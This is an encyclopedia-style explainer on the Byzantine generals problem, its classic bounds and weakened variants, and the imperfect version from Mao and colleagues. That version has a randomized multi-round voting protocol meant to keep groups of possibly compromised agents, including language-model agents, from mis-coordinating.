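# The Imperfect Byzantine Generals Problem: coordinating agents when some are compromised

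## The Byzantine generals problem

In the Byzantine generals problem, a problem in distributed computing, a group of agents who can communicate only by sending messages must agree on a joint decision, while some of them are faulty or hostile and nobody knows which. The agents may be flight computers, servers, robots or programs built on language models. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) worked out when the problem has a solution. All three were computer scientists at SRI International, a research institute in California. Two years later they retold the problem as a story about an army in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which gave the problem its name.

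The classic Byzantine generals problem requires all the loyal generals to do the same thing. The imperfect Byzantine generals problem, a recent variant described in *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2024), requires only that enough of them act together or that none of them acts. How useful this weaker requirement is depends on how hard the original is to meet.

### The story and its two conditions

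Several divisions of the Byzantine army are camped outside an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals communicate only by messenger. After watching the enemy, they must decide on a common plan, such as attacking or retreating. Some of the generals are traitors, who may do anything, including conspire, to keep the loyal generals from agreeing.

Lamport later wrote, in a note on the 1982 paper, that its main purpose was to give the problem this name. Blanton (2026), in the lecture slides *Byzantine Agreement*, quotes his reasoning that the dining philosophers problem had received more attention than it deserved because it was presented as a story. In the Byzantine generals problem, a traitor can be a processor with a bad bit in its memory or one that an enemy has taken over.

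In plainer terms, a loyal general is a benign agent, which follows the protocol. A traitor is a compromised agent, or attacker, which may send any message to anyone, through fault or malice. Let there be n benign agents and t attackers, N = n + t in all. Each agent starts with a value, 1 for attack or 0 for retreat, and ends with an action. Whatever the attackers do, two conditions must hold:

- Agreement: all benign agents take the same action.
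- Consistency: if all benign agents start with the same value, they act on that value.

Either condition is trivial to satisfy alone, since generals who always retreat satisfy Agreement and generals who each follow their own opinion satisfy Consistency. The difficulty is satisfying both at once. If the benign agents start out divided, they can take either action, as long as they all take the same one. Lamport and colleagues defend this by arguing that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan is a bad one.

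### Rounds, links and equivocation

The problem assumes that communication is more reliable than it is in practice. Agents send messages in synchronous rounds, and all the messages from one round arrive before the next begins. The network is complete, so every agent can send messages directly to every other. Lamport and colleagues also assume that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent them, and that the receiver can detect when an expected message is missing. In real machines, detecting a missing message requires a time-out, which in turn requires a known maximum delay and nearly synchronized clocks.

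A traitor cannot tamper with messages between two loyal generals. He controls only the messages he sends, but he can still disrupt agreement by sending different messages to different recipients in the same round. This is called equivocation.

Five generals decide by majority vote whether to attack or retreat. Two favour attack, two favour retreat, and the fifth is a traitor. He tells the first pair that he votes to attack and the second pair that he votes to retreat. Each of the first pair counts three votes for attack, and each of the second pair counts three for retreat. Half the loyal generals therefore attack while the other half retreat, although they all counted correctly.

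A general who dies causes much less trouble than a traitor. If he sends nothing to anyone, the others can all assume the same default. If his last messages reached only some of the others, those generals can pass them on accurately. Pease and colleagues proved that if faulty processors can withhold information they have received but cannot falsify it, the nonfaulty ones can reach a common view no matter how many are faulty. When generals can lie, relaying is no longer a reliable fix, because the general passing on a message may have changed it.

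### Three generals, one traitor

Lamport and colleagues simplify the problem by considering one general's message at a time. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

Suppose there is a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. In the first case, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander ordered him to.

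Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 honestly reports what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from his colleague. He cannot tell the two situations apart, so he must attack here too. The same reasoning applies to Lieutenant 2. He has an order to retreat and a contrary report from a colleague who may be lying, so he must retreat while the other loyal lieutenant attacks.

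More rounds of messages would not help the loyal generals, because the traitor can keep up both of his stories for as long as they ask. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" advises readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one and refers them to the rigorous proof in Pease, Shostak and Lamport's 1980 paper, which covers any number of rounds, even infinitely many.

The result extends to larger armies by a neat reduction. Suppose someone had a protocol that let 3t generals, or fewer, cope with t traitors. Three generals could then run it among themselves, each playing the parts of up to t of the imagined ones. One real traitor would account for at most t imagined traitors, so the protocol would succeed, and the three generals would have solved a case that has no solution. With unsigned messages, then, the problem is solvable only if

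N ≥ 3t + 1.

A group needs at least four generals to tolerate one traitor, seven to tolerate two, and ten to tolerate three. According to Lamport's note on the 1980 paper, people had generally assumed until then that a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty processor.

Four generals are enough to handle one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each then follows the majority of the three reports he holds. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has at least two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and repeat what they were told, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same decision, even if the commander's orders were contradictory. For t traitors, the procedure is applied recursively and takes t + 1 rounds. With N generals,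 the last round alone can take (N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − t − 1) messages, which is 3,024 for ten generals and three traitors.

### Interactive consistency

The generals can use the commander's procedure to hold a vote if each takes a turn as commander and sends out his own starting value. Every loyal general then holds a list of N values. Pease and colleagues call the resulting guarantee interactive consistency, which means that all benign agents hold the same list and that the entry for each benign agent is its true value. The entry for an attacker can be anything, as long as it is the same on all benign agents' lists. The benign agents don't need to identify the attackers.

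Once the lists match, any fixed rule applied to them gives identical results, so Agreement holds. If the rule is majority vote, Consistency also holds, because n matching values out of N are a majority whenever N ≥ 3t + 1. One of the original uses was to let computers average their clock readings and all get the same result.

Interactive consistency provides much more than a joint decision, though. Every agent learns how every other agent voted, and they all learn the same thing. A task that needs less than this may require fewer agents.

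### What signatures change

The three-generals argument depends on a lieutenant being able to misreport an order. Unforgeable signatures prevent this. A traitorous commander can still equivocate by signing one order to attack and another to retreat, but the lieutenants can show each other the orders they received. Each then sees two contradictory orders with the same signature, knows the commander is a traitor, and falls back on the same default.

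With more traitors, the danger is in the last round. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, shows this with a protocol that almost works. It has one traitor and two rounds, and the lieutenants forward any signed order they receive. A traitorous commander stays silent in round one and sends a signed order to a single lieutenant in round two. That lieutenant then has an order the others haven't seen and no round left in which to forward it.

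The remedy is to judge a message by when it arrives as well as by who signed it. In round r, an agent accepts an order only if it carries r different signatures, including the commander's. The agent then adds its own signature and passes the order on. An order accepted in round t + 1 therefore carries t + 1 signatures. There are only t attackers, so at least one signature belongs to a benign agent, which has already sent the order to everyone. All benign agents therefore end up with the same set of orders. If the set contains exactly one order, they obey it. Otherwise, they use the default.

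Lamport and colleagues had already found a signed protocol that copes with any number of traitors. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong (1982) reduced the number of messages required from exponential to proportional to the square of N, still in t + 1 rounds. They also proved that, even with signatures, no protocol can guarantee agreement in t rounds or fewer (provided N > t + 1). This holds whatever information the agents exchange, even if the faulty ones do nothing worse than fail to relay messages.

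The "any number of traitors" result applies only to the version with a commander. Where every agent has a starting value and Consistency must hold, the benign agents have to be in the majority, N ≥ 2t + 1, even with perfect signatures. This follows from a standard symmetry argument. Suppose half the agents start with 1, the other half start with 0, and all of them follow the protocol. If the protocol must work even when half the agents are compromised, those who start with 1 must allow for the possibility that the entire other half is compromised but following the protocol. Consistency then requires them to act on 1. The other half must act on 0 for the same reason, so Agreement fails. Signatures can't prevent this because no agent has forged a message.

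### A common coin

The limit of t + 1 rounds holds for protocols that must always succeed by a fixed deadline. *Randomized Byzantine Generals* (Rabin, 1983) avoids this limit by using randomness. In each repeated cycle, every process polls the others and notes the most common value and how many votes it received. All the processes then learn the same random bit, which determines how many votes are enough to adopt that value.

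A fixed threshold would fail for the reason the five generals discovered. If the rule is "half the votes", attackers can arrange for some benign processes to count just over half and others just under. Rabin uses two thresholds, N/2 and N − 2t, and the coin determines which one applies after the votes are in. With eleven processes and one attacker, the threshold is either six votes or nine. The attacker can't make the processes' counts differ enough to span that gap, so either every benign process counts at least six votes for the same value, or every one counts fewer than nine. In the first case, a threshold of six makes them all adopt the value, while in the second, a threshold of nine makes them all reject what they have and record that the system is faulty, which is also an agreement. Whatever the attacker does, one of the two coin results leads to agreement, and he has to act before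 he knows the result.

Each cycle therefore reaches agreement with a probability of at least one half, and agreement persists once reached, so the chance of failure after R cycles is at most 2^−R. A second version never errs but has no fixed deadline, and it takes four rounds on average, regardless of N and t. Rabin's protocol requires t < N/10 when messages may take arbitrarily long and t < N/4 when rounds are synchronous. Both limits are stricter than one third, so it needs more generals to tolerate the same number of traitors.

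The number of rounds depends on how the coin is tossed. If each agent tosses its own, as in a protocol that Ben-Or published independently, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with N, because the agents have to wait until enough of their tosses coincide. Rabin has a trusted dealer prepare the random bits beforehand and split each one into pieces, so that it takes t + 1 agents to reconstruct a bit and the attackers cannot read it early on their own. This preparation matters because agents cannot agree on a fair coin in fewer rounds than Byzantine agreement itself requires, as *Flipping coins in many pockets* (1984) proves. Later researchers had the agents build the coin among themselves, without a dealer, but simply assuming a common coin means assuming a good part of the solution. Mao and colleagues make this assumption in their protocol for the imperfect problem, which uses a shared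 randomizer, a source of random bits that all agents can read and that attackers can neither predict nor bias.

### More agreement than the task needs

Ten predators might be hunting a prey that any three of them can bring down. Four are close to it and want to attack. Under Agreement, they may attack only if the other six do too, including those across the field who can't see the prey. Consistency doesn't apply because the predators disagree, so the classic conditions allow either all ten to attack or none. Both results are odd, since four attackers would be enough. The dangerous outcome is that only one or two attack.

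Mao and colleagues take this example from a simulated hunt that researchers use to study cooperation among learning agents, in which the prey may kill a lone predator. They find the same structure in the threshold public goods game from experimental economics. Players pay into a common pot, which yields a benefit only if the contributions pass a threshold. Not every player needs to contribute, but those who pay into a pot that falls short lose their money.

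In both cases the classic problem treats a harmless outcome, where enough agents act but some stay out, as just as much a failure as the harmful one. A natural weaker requirement is that either at least k willing agents act, where k is the number the task needs, or none does.

A weaker requirement is not always easier to meet. In 1982, Lamport and colleagues considered a relaxation in which the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, and showed that it still takes 3t + 1 generals to tolerate t traitors. If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, the commander could signal "attack" by naming one o'clock and "retreat" by naming two. A lieutenant who settles on a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settles on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask his colleague and copy his decision, or retreat if the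 colleague had not reached one either. Since the times of two loyal lieutenants differ by at most ten minutes, one could not attack while the other retreated. They would therefore have reached exact agreement, which is impossible for three generals with one traitor. Relaxing how precisely the generals must agree does not make the problem easier, and any saving from relaxing how many of them must agree needs its own proof.

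## The imperfect version and earlier weakened versions

Mao and colleagues keep the names of the two classic conditions but change what each requires. A benign agent's starting value is now an observation, where 1 means the agent sees an opportunity for joint action, such as a prey within reach. A benign agent that starts with 1 is called willing, and S is the number of willing agents. The task also has a coordination threshold, k, the smallest number of willing agents that must act together for the action to succeed.

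| | Classic problem | Imperfect problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | All n benign agents take the same action. | The number of willing agents that act is either 0 or at least k. |
| Consistency | If all n benign agents start with the same value, 1 or 0, they all act on it. | If all n benign agents are willing, at least k of them act. |
| Who may act | Any benign agent, whatever its starting value | Only willing agents |

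Both conditions must hold whatever the attackers do. Agreement fails if at least one but fewer than k willing agents act. Mao and colleagues call this mis-coordination.

Unlike the classic condition, the new Agreement condition treats acting and staying out differently. An agent can safely stay out as long as at least k others act, but acting in too small a group is always a failure.

The imperfect problem keeps only half of the classic Consistency condition. It omits the case where all benign agents start with 0, because an agent that starts with 0 is not allowed to act. The other clauses also rule out action whenever fewer than k agents are willing, since there cannot then be k willing actors and Agreement permits no smaller number except zero.

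The definition would be odd without the rule about who may act. Both conditions count only willing agents, so five unwilling agents could join a hunt without changing the count, and neither condition would rule this out. Mao and colleagues therefore state the rule separately. The rule suits their example because a predator that cannot see the prey cannot help catch it.

The definition can also be written as a reward function, the form used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. The benign agents earn one point or none, as a group. If all n are willing, they earn the point when at least k of them act. If fewer than k are willing, they earn it when nobody acts. In every other case, they earn it when either at least k willing agents act or none does. The classic problem has a similar reward function, but with "all n act" in place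 of "at least k act", and inaction is required only when every benign agent starts with 0.

These points restate the definition and don't measure what a task is worth. If enough predators are willing to catch a prey but one benign predator is not, they earn the same point for letting the prey go as for catching it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge the difference, writing that their focus is "on robustness rather than expected return".

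The work exists in three versions. The full preprint, with the proofs in an appendix, dates from October 2024. Mao and colleagues then published a three-page extended abstract at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems held in Detroit in May 2025. It repeats both definitions and states the main theorem without proof. They followed it with a twelve-page chapter in Springer's proceedings of an August 2025 conference on artificial general intelligence. The chapter lists five of the six original authors and refers readers to the preprint for the appendix.

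### Attackers and their messages

An attacker in this problem need not have hostile intent. Mao and colleagues have in mind groups of AI agents from different manufacturers that work together on a temporary job and communicate in ordinary language. A language model may hallucinate, or produce a confident falsehood, and so announce one thing and do another. An outsider may take over an agent or tamper with the messages that self-driving vehicles send each other. An agent that fails to understand the protocol also counts as an attacker. All of these count toward the same limit, t, and the benign agents do not know which agents are compromised.

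Agents like these may also lack a reliable way to broadcast, so attackers can equivocate by sending different messages to different agents, as the traitors in the classic problem can.

Attackers influence the result only through what they tell the benign agents. Agreement counts only benign agents, so a compromised robot that turns up and helps does not count towards k. The problem also does not cover a compromised robot that pushes the others off course. The same is true of the classic problem, but it hardly matters there because the only question is what the loyal generals decide. It matters more for robots and software agents, whose actions can do damage directly.

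In their version for learning agents, Mao and colleagues explicitly restrict the attack to the communication channels of t agents, leaving those agents' actions alone. The agents move about in a simulated world and earn rewards as a group. An agent becomes willing by choosing the move "propose to catch", which it does when its learned policy rates that move highest. It then takes part in a vote. If the vote succeeds, the agent tries to catch the prey, and if not, it does nothing for that step. The agents therefore learn when to be willing, whereas the abstract problem takes willingness as given.

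### Five benign agents and one attacker

Mao and colleagues illustrate the problem with n = 5, t = 1 and k = 3. There are six agents, and any three willing ones are enough for the task. The definition gives the following outcomes, shown next to those of the classic problem.

| Willing agents (S) | Willing agents that may act | Forbidden numbers | Classic problem: benign agents that may act |
|---|---|---|---|
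| 2 | 0 | 1, 2 | 0 or 5 |
| 3 | 0 or 3 | 1, 2 | 0 or 5 |
| 4 | 0, 3 or 4 | 1, 2 | 0 or 5 |
| 5 | 3, 4 or 5 | 0, 1, 2 | 5 |

With four willing agents, the imperfect problem allows three to go ahead even if the attacker has misled the fourth into dropping out, which the classic problem doesn't permit. With two willing agents, the imperfect problem is stricter because it requires all five benign agents to stay out. The classic problem would let all five attack, including the three who were against it.

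A protocol for the classic problem doesn't automatically solve the imperfect one, even though the imperfect one looks weaker. If only two agents are willing and the classic protocol returns "attack", telling the unwilling agents to stay at home makes things worse, because the two willing agents then attack alone.

Interactive consistency gets round this, although Mao and colleagues do not discuss it. Once all benign agents hold the same list of votes, each willing agent can act if the list contains at least k + t votes in favour. At most t of those votes come from attackers, so at least k come from willing agents, who all act because they hold the same list. In the six-agent example, the threshold is four votes. Two willing agents and a lying attacker produce only three, so nobody acts. A third willing agent brings the total to four on every list, and all three act. The method needs N ≥ 3t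 + 1 for the lists to match and n ≥ k + t for Consistency to hold.

So under these two conditions, methods known since 1980 can solve the imperfect problem. A new protocol is worth having only if it tolerates more attackers or uses less communication.

The trivial strategies still fail. If agents never act, they violate Consistency when all five are willing. If every willing agent acts on its own observation, they violate Agreement when only one or two are willing. The agents have to tell five willing agents from two using messages that may be false, but they have some freedom when three or four are willing.

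### What the definition leaves open

That freedom is very large. Consistency applies only if every benign agent is willing, so a single unwilling one removes any obligation to act. If a task needs three agents and 99 of 100 benign agents are willing, doing nothing is still allowed. Likewise, the ten predators, of whom four are close to the prey, could always ignore it and still satisfy the definition.

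Mao and colleagues write that Consistency requires cooperation if the number of available agents is "super-sufficient", but the formal condition covers only the case S = n. Their protocol does act in some cases where the definition does not require action, but another protocol could meet the definition and be much less useful.

Not every permitted inaction is achievable, however, because the agents don't know who the attacker is. Number the agents in the example from 1 to 6. In one situation, agents 1 to 5 are benign and willing, and agent 6 is an attacker that behaves exactly like an honest unwilling agent. At least three of agents 1 to 5 must then act. In another situation, agent 6 really is an honest unwilling agent, and agent 5 is an attacker that behaves exactly like an honest willing one. Every message is the same in both situations, so the agents behave in the same way. At least two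 of agents 1 to 4 therefore act in the second situation, and Agreement then requires a third. Although only four benign agents are willing and the definition on its face would let them stay out, no correct protocol can have them do so. (This argument, too, is an inference from the definition and not one of Mao and colleagues' results.)

The attacker can remove that pressure by voting no. With four willing agents, one unwilling agent and an attacker that opposes the action, there are only four votes in favour, and a protocol may hold back for ever. An attacker can therefore waste the group's opportunities much more easily than it can split the group. This suits predators that would die if they attacked alone, since losing a predator is worse than missing a meal, but it would suit sensors that have to raise an alarm poorly.

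When k = 1, Agreement permits any number of actors from 0 to n, so mis-coordination cannot occur. Each willing agent can act without sending a message. This strategy also satisfies Consistency, which requires at least one actor when all benign agents are willing.

At the other extreme, k = n, the permitted numbers are 0 and n. The action goes ahead if all benign agents are willing, and otherwise nobody acts, so each benign agent has a veto. This version has no solution with even one attacker, because the attacker's vote can replace an unwilling agent's vote. The definition is interesting between these extremes, where the task needs several agents but not all of them.

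### Relaxing what happens after a fault

Other researchers had weakened the Byzantine generals problem before Mao and colleagues did. Most earlier versions relax one of the two conditions and keep the other, which often reduces the resources needed by less than one would expect.

*The Weak Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, 1983) keeps Agreement but weakens Consistency. In the version with a commander, the 1982 paper by Lamport and colleagues required the loyal lieutenants to obey him whenever he was loyal. The weak version requires this only when there are no traitors. If there is even one, the loyal lieutenants may settle on any value, as long as it is the same one. If every agent has a starting value, the weak condition is that they must adopt a unanimous value when no agent is faulty.

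The practical case behind this is atomic commitment, which Lamport calls the transaction commit problem. Suppose a bank transfer moves money from an account in one database to an account in another. Both databases must record the transfer, or neither. A coordinator decides whether to commit or abort the transaction, and a "no" from any site aborts it everywhere. A site failure may also abort it, even if every site was ready to commit. The bank can retry an aborted transfer, but if only the withdrawal is recorded, the money is lost.

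This relaxation doesn't reduce the number of agents needed. Lamport proved that the weak problem, like the original, has an exact solution only if fewer than one third of the processes are faulty. The three-generals argument can't prove this, because it requires a lieutenant to obey a loyal commander even when the other lieutenant is a traitor, and the weak problem doesn't require that.

Lamport's proof instead uses a long chain of situations. Each situation has three processes in a circle and two possible values, T and F. At one end of the chain the processes see only T, and at the other they see only F. Each situation in between has one faulty process, which lies only about messages that have already travelled a certain net distance round the circle. That distance changes by one from each situation to the next. Any two neighbouring situations share a nonfaulty process that receives the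 same messages in both, so it must choose the same value in both. By Agreement, the other nonfaulty process in each situation must choose that value too, so the choice can't change anywhere along the chain.

But the decision has to change somewhere along the chain. If the protocol always ends within a fixed number of rounds, then far enough along the chain the lies concern messages that would need more rounds than that to arrive. The processes there see only T, as they would if none were faulty, so the weak condition requires them to choose T. At the other end they must choose F for the same reason. This contradiction rules out a protocol for three processes and one fault, and the usual grouping argument extends the result to larger numbers.

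The argument depends on the protocol ending, and the weak problem does become easier without that requirement. Lamport found a procedure that works with any number of faulty processes if the values are numbers and approximate equality is enough. In the first round, the commander sends his value to everyone. In each later round, every process sends everyone the value it holds and adopts the largest value it receives. After R rounds, each process takes the average of the values it held.

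Any value that an honest process holds in one round reaches all the others in the next, so no honest process can be more than one round behind another. If all values lie between −D and D, the averages of two honest processes differ by less than 2D/R after R rounds. With 100 rounds, the difference is less than D/50. The original problem has no approximate solution of this kind once a third of the processes are faulty. In a later note on *The Weak Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport called the weak problem "easier" (his quotation marks) because it has these approximate solutions.

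The procedure also limits disagreement on yes-or-no decisions, although Lamport does not draw this conclusion. If the values are 0 and 1, an honest process that holds a 1 passes it to all the others by the next round, and no honest process goes back to 0. The honest processes can therefore disagree in at most one round. If a shared randomizer picks one of the R rounds after the attackers have sent their messages, and each honest process acts on the value it held in that round, they disagree with a probability of at most 1/R. Mao and colleagues rely on the same effect in their protocol, where a dangerous split lasts for only one round and the attackers don't know which round will be the last.

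Lamport's procedure can't be used unchanged for the imperfect problem, because one faulty process that sends a 1 drives every honest process to 1. The weak problem permits this, since a fault has occurred. In a hunt, however, one compromised predator could send the others after prey that nobody had seen. The imperfect problem is stricter than the weak problem on two points. It forbids action when fewer than k benign agents are willing, however many attackers there are, and it requires action when all benign agents are willing, even if the attackers object.

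### Relaxing how closely the decisions match

Other researchers relaxed Agreement but kept the link between starting values and results. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) studies approximate agreement, in which each process starts with a real number, such as a clock time or a sensor reading. The final values of the nonfaulty processes must lie within some small distance ε of each other, and each must lie within the range of those processes' starting values. So if the nonfaulty processes all start with the same number, they must all end with it.

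In each round of their method, every process sends its current value to all the others and discards the t highest and t lowest values it receives. Its new value is the average of the smallest remaining value and every t-th one after it. Discarding t values at each end prevents the faulty processes from moving an honest process's value outside the range of the honest values.

Suppose three honest sensors read 20, 22 and 24 degrees, and a fourth, faulty sensor reports 0 to one of them and 100 to another. The sensor that received the 0 holds 0, 20, 22 and 24. It drops the 0 and the 24 and averages the other two to get 21. The sensor that received the 100 drops the 100 and the 20 and gets 23. The honest readings were four degrees apart and are now at most two degrees apart. With N ≥ 3t + 1, the gap shrinks by at least half in every round, and it shrinks faster when a smaller share of the processes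 is faulty. With ten processes and one fault, each round shrinks the gap to an eighth of its size or less.

In a synchronous system, this relaxation does not remove the one-third limit, as the example of the generals who had to attack within ten minutes of each other shows. Dolev and colleagues note that their method can sometimes finish in fewer than t + 1 rounds. The relaxation helps more in asynchronous systems, where messages may take arbitrarily long and a slow process looks the same as a dead one. In these systems, no protocol that is certain to finish can guarantee exact agreement if even one process may be faulty. Approximate agreement is still possible, with a method that needs more than five times as many processes as faults.

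Bringing the agents' values close together is not enough when they must decide whether to attack, because each agent either attacks or does not. An agent could round its final value to 0 or 1, but then two agents with 0.49 and 0.51 would do opposite things.

Another way to relax Agreement is k-set agreement, which lets processes choose different values, as long as they choose no more than k different values in total. Each chosen value must be some process's starting value. Chaudhuri defined this problem in *More Choices Allow More Faults* (1992; journal version 1993). This k is a maximum number of different decisions, whereas the coordination threshold is a minimum number of actors. To distinguish the two, d will stand for Chaudhuri's k, so d = 1 is ordinary agreement.

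Chaudhuri showed that the relaxed problem has a simple solution in an asynchronous system if at most d − 1 processes crash. In one solution, d appointed processes send out their starting values, and every process adopts the first one it receives. At least one of the appointed processes survives, so no process waits forever, and processes can adopt only the values those d processes sent. De Prisco, Malkhi and Reiter cite later proofs that the problem is solvable with t crashes only if t < d. In the extreme case, a process must be able to finish even if all the others stop. Saks and Zaharoglou proved in *Wait-Free k-Set Agreement Is Impossible* that the processes then can't reduce the number of decisions at all.

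These results concern processes that crash. *On k-set consensus problems in asynchronous systems* (De Prisco et al., 2001) was the first study of the problem with Byzantine faults. It found that whether the problem can be solved depends on exactly how decisions must relate to starting values. A small change in Consistency could likewise alter what is possible in the imperfect problem.

In synchronous systems, allowing more than one decision can reduce the number of rounds needed. In *Tight Bounds for Connectivity and Set Agreement in Byzantine Synchronous Systems*, Mendes and Herlihy (2015) proved that t Byzantine faults require at least ⌈t/d⌉ + 1 rounds when up to d different decisions are allowed, where the brackets mean rounding up. Six faults therefore require seven rounds for a single decision, four if two decisions are acceptable, and three if three are. They also indicate protocols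 that achieve this number when there are many more processes than faults.

Signatures also make it possible to use fewer rounds in exchange for more disagreement. *Some New Results With k-Set Agreement* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Safir, 2023) gives a signed protocol that takes only two rounds and tolerates any number of faults, but allows more disagreement as the share of honest processes falls. It works for any d of at least ⌊N/n⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. If six of ten processes are faulty, N/n is 2.5, so the honest processes may end up with three different decisions after two rounds. A conventional agreement protocol can reduce this to two, the minimum, but takes t + 1 rounds, which is seven in this case.

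Set agreement is useful when there are many possible values, but it doesn't help when there are only two. If the only choices are attack and retreat, allowing two different decisions permits every outcome. One general attacking while nine retreat counts as two decisions, and so does an even split. Set agreement limits only the number of different decisions, but whether an attack succeeds depends on how many agents make each one.

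### Leaving some agents out

Almost-everywhere agreement, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues set out in a 1988 journal article, does relax the number of agents that must agree. Nearly all benign agents must reach the same decision, but a small number may go without any guarantee. This version drops the assumption that every agent can send messages directly to every other. In a sparse network, where each agent has only a few neighbours, attackers may surround a benign agent and control everything it hears, and no protocol can help that agent. Allowing for these exceptions makes agreement possible in networks with far fewer links.

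Almost-everywhere agreement looks like the closest relative of the imperfect problem, since both accept that some benign agents will not join the rest. They differ in what those agents may do. In almost-everywhere agreement, an agent that loses touch with the majority may decide anything, so it may attack alone when the majority retreats. In the imperfect problem, the agents left out must stay out of the attack, because Agreement rules out a lone attacker. Mao and colleagues can guarantee this partly because they still assume a complete network.

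### A minimum number of actors

None of these five earlier versions makes the success of an action depend on how many agents take part. The weak problem and atomic commitment require everyone to do the same thing. Approximate agreement limits how far apart decisions can be, and set agreement limits how many different decisions there can be. Almost-everywhere agreement requires a large group, but the size of that group depends on the network and the attackers, not on the task. The imperfect problem introduces a minimum number of actors set by the task, with the exception that having no actors is always safe from mis-coordination.

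The imperfect problem also differs from the classic one in that only willing agents may act. In the classic problem, a general who voted to retreat may have to attack. Atomic commitment respects a refusal by stopping everyone, so any site can veto the whole transaction. In the imperfect problem, a benign agent that refuses stays out, and the others can go ahead without it if there are enough of them.

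The minimum makes agreement easier because the protocol can still succeed after losing some willing agents. The willingness rule makes it harder because agents that were not willing at the start cannot replace those that drop out. If exactly k agents are willing, losing one to an attacker's lies is enough to turn a successful action into mis-coordination.

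## The voting protocol and its proof

The simplest approach to the imperfect problem is a single vote. Every willing agent tells all the others that it is in favour. Each willing agent then counts the votes it has received, plus its own, and acts if the total reaches a fixed threshold. Mao and colleagues use their six-agent example to show that this fails. Their protocol repeats the vote and stops after a number of rounds that the attackers cannot predict.

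### Why a single vote fails

The example has five benign agents, one attacker and a task that needs three willing agents. A threshold of three votes is too low because, if only two agents are willing, the attacker can tell both that it is in favour too. Each then counts three votes, and the two act without a third willing agent. This is false coordination, in which the attackers' votes make too small a group of willing agents believe that it is large enough.

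A threshold of four prevents this, because two willing agents and one liar can cast only three yes votes. But suppose three agents are willing, and the attacker votes yes to one of them and no to the other two. The first agent counts four votes and acts, while the other two count three and stay out, even though there were enough willing agents for the task.

Raising the threshold to five moves the problem from three willing agents to four. Three are now safe because none of them can count more than four votes. With four, the attacker can vote yes to only one of them, which then counts five votes and acts alone while the other three count four and give up.

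Mao and colleagues consider only thresholds of four and five. The same trick defeats any fixed threshold θ from 2 to N if the task needs at least two agents, although they do not prove this.

- If θ is at most n + 1, consider the situation where θ − 1 agents are willing. They are one vote short, and one attacker gives the missing vote to just one of them.
- If θ is greater than n + 1, consider the situation where all n benign agents are willing. They are θ − n votes short, which is no more than t. That many attackers vote yes to one agent and no to the rest.

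Either way, exactly one willing agent acts, which is fewer than k. The remaining thresholds are no better, because a lone willing agent acts on its own vote if the threshold is one, and no agent ever acts if the threshold is above N.

A more complicated counting rule wouldn't help if it is deterministic and all the agents use the same one. An agent that counts only its own vote must stay out, because it may be the only willing agent. An agent that counts n votes must act, because all the benign agents may be willing and all the attackers silent. So for some c between 1 and n, agents stay out when they count c votes and act when they count c + 1. When c agents are willing, one attacker can send an extra vote to just one of them, which then acts while the others stay out.

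Equivocation causes all of this. If every attacker had to send everyone the same vote, a single vote with a threshold of k + t would be enough (provided n ≥ k + t), as it is when interactive consistency gives all agents the same list.

Randomness helps even with one round. In the example, a threshold of four fails only when three agents are willing, and a threshold of five fails only when four are. If a shared coin picked one of the two after all the votes were in, the attacker would succeed at most half the time. Rabin used the same trick in the classic problem. With m possible thresholds, k + t, k + 2t and so on up to k + mt, the attackers could exploit at most one in any situation, so their chance of success would be at most 1/m. This extension is not in Mao and colleagues' work either. But it requires n ≥ k + mt benign agents, so reducing the risk to one in five in the example would take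 eight. Mao and colleagues reduce the risk by adding rounds instead of agents.

### The protocol step by step

They call their method the (k, λ)-protocol. The margin, λ, is the number of votes above k that an agent must count in order to stay in for another round. The protocol runs as follows:

1. A shared randomizer draws the number of the last round, L, which is at least 1. The agents and attackers may know the probabilities, but not the number drawn.
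2. Every agent broadcasts its observation, 1 if it is willing and 0 if it is not. Call this round 0.
3. In each round from 1 to L, every agent that is still in counts the yes votes it received in the round before. If it has at least k + λ, it votes yes again and stays in. If not, it drops out.
4. After round L, every agent that is still in counts the yes votes from that round, and acts if it has at least k.

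Votes and decisions are 0 by default, so an agent that has dropped out counts as voting no. It cannot rejoin, because only an agent that voted yes in one round may vote yes in the next. The same rule keeps unwilling agents out from the start, as the definition of the problem requires.

The main theorem sets λ = t. An agent can receive at most t false votes, so one that counts k + t votes knows that at least k came from willing agents. A smaller λ lets more groups go ahead but removes that guarantee.

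An agent cannot tell from its own count whether the others have also counted enough votes. If it has exactly k + t votes, it may be the only agent the attackers supported. Repeating the vote deals with this because, if most of the others have dropped out, their votes will be missing from the next count.

The randomizer in effect selects one of two thresholds. If voting continues, the agents compare the latest count with k + t, and if it stops, they compare it with k. In the six-agent example, the thresholds are four and three. As in Rabin's protocol, the attackers must send their votes without knowing which threshold will apply, but here the choice of threshold also determines whether there is another round.

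### Theorem 1

For λ = t, Mao and colleagues prove that the protocol is robust against any attack with a confidence of 1 − maxᵣ P(L = r). Put as a limit on the risk,

P(mis-coordination) ≤ maxᵣ P(L = r).

The right-hand side is the probability of the most likely last round. If L is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5, this probability is one fifth. If everyone knows in advance when the voting will end, it is 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

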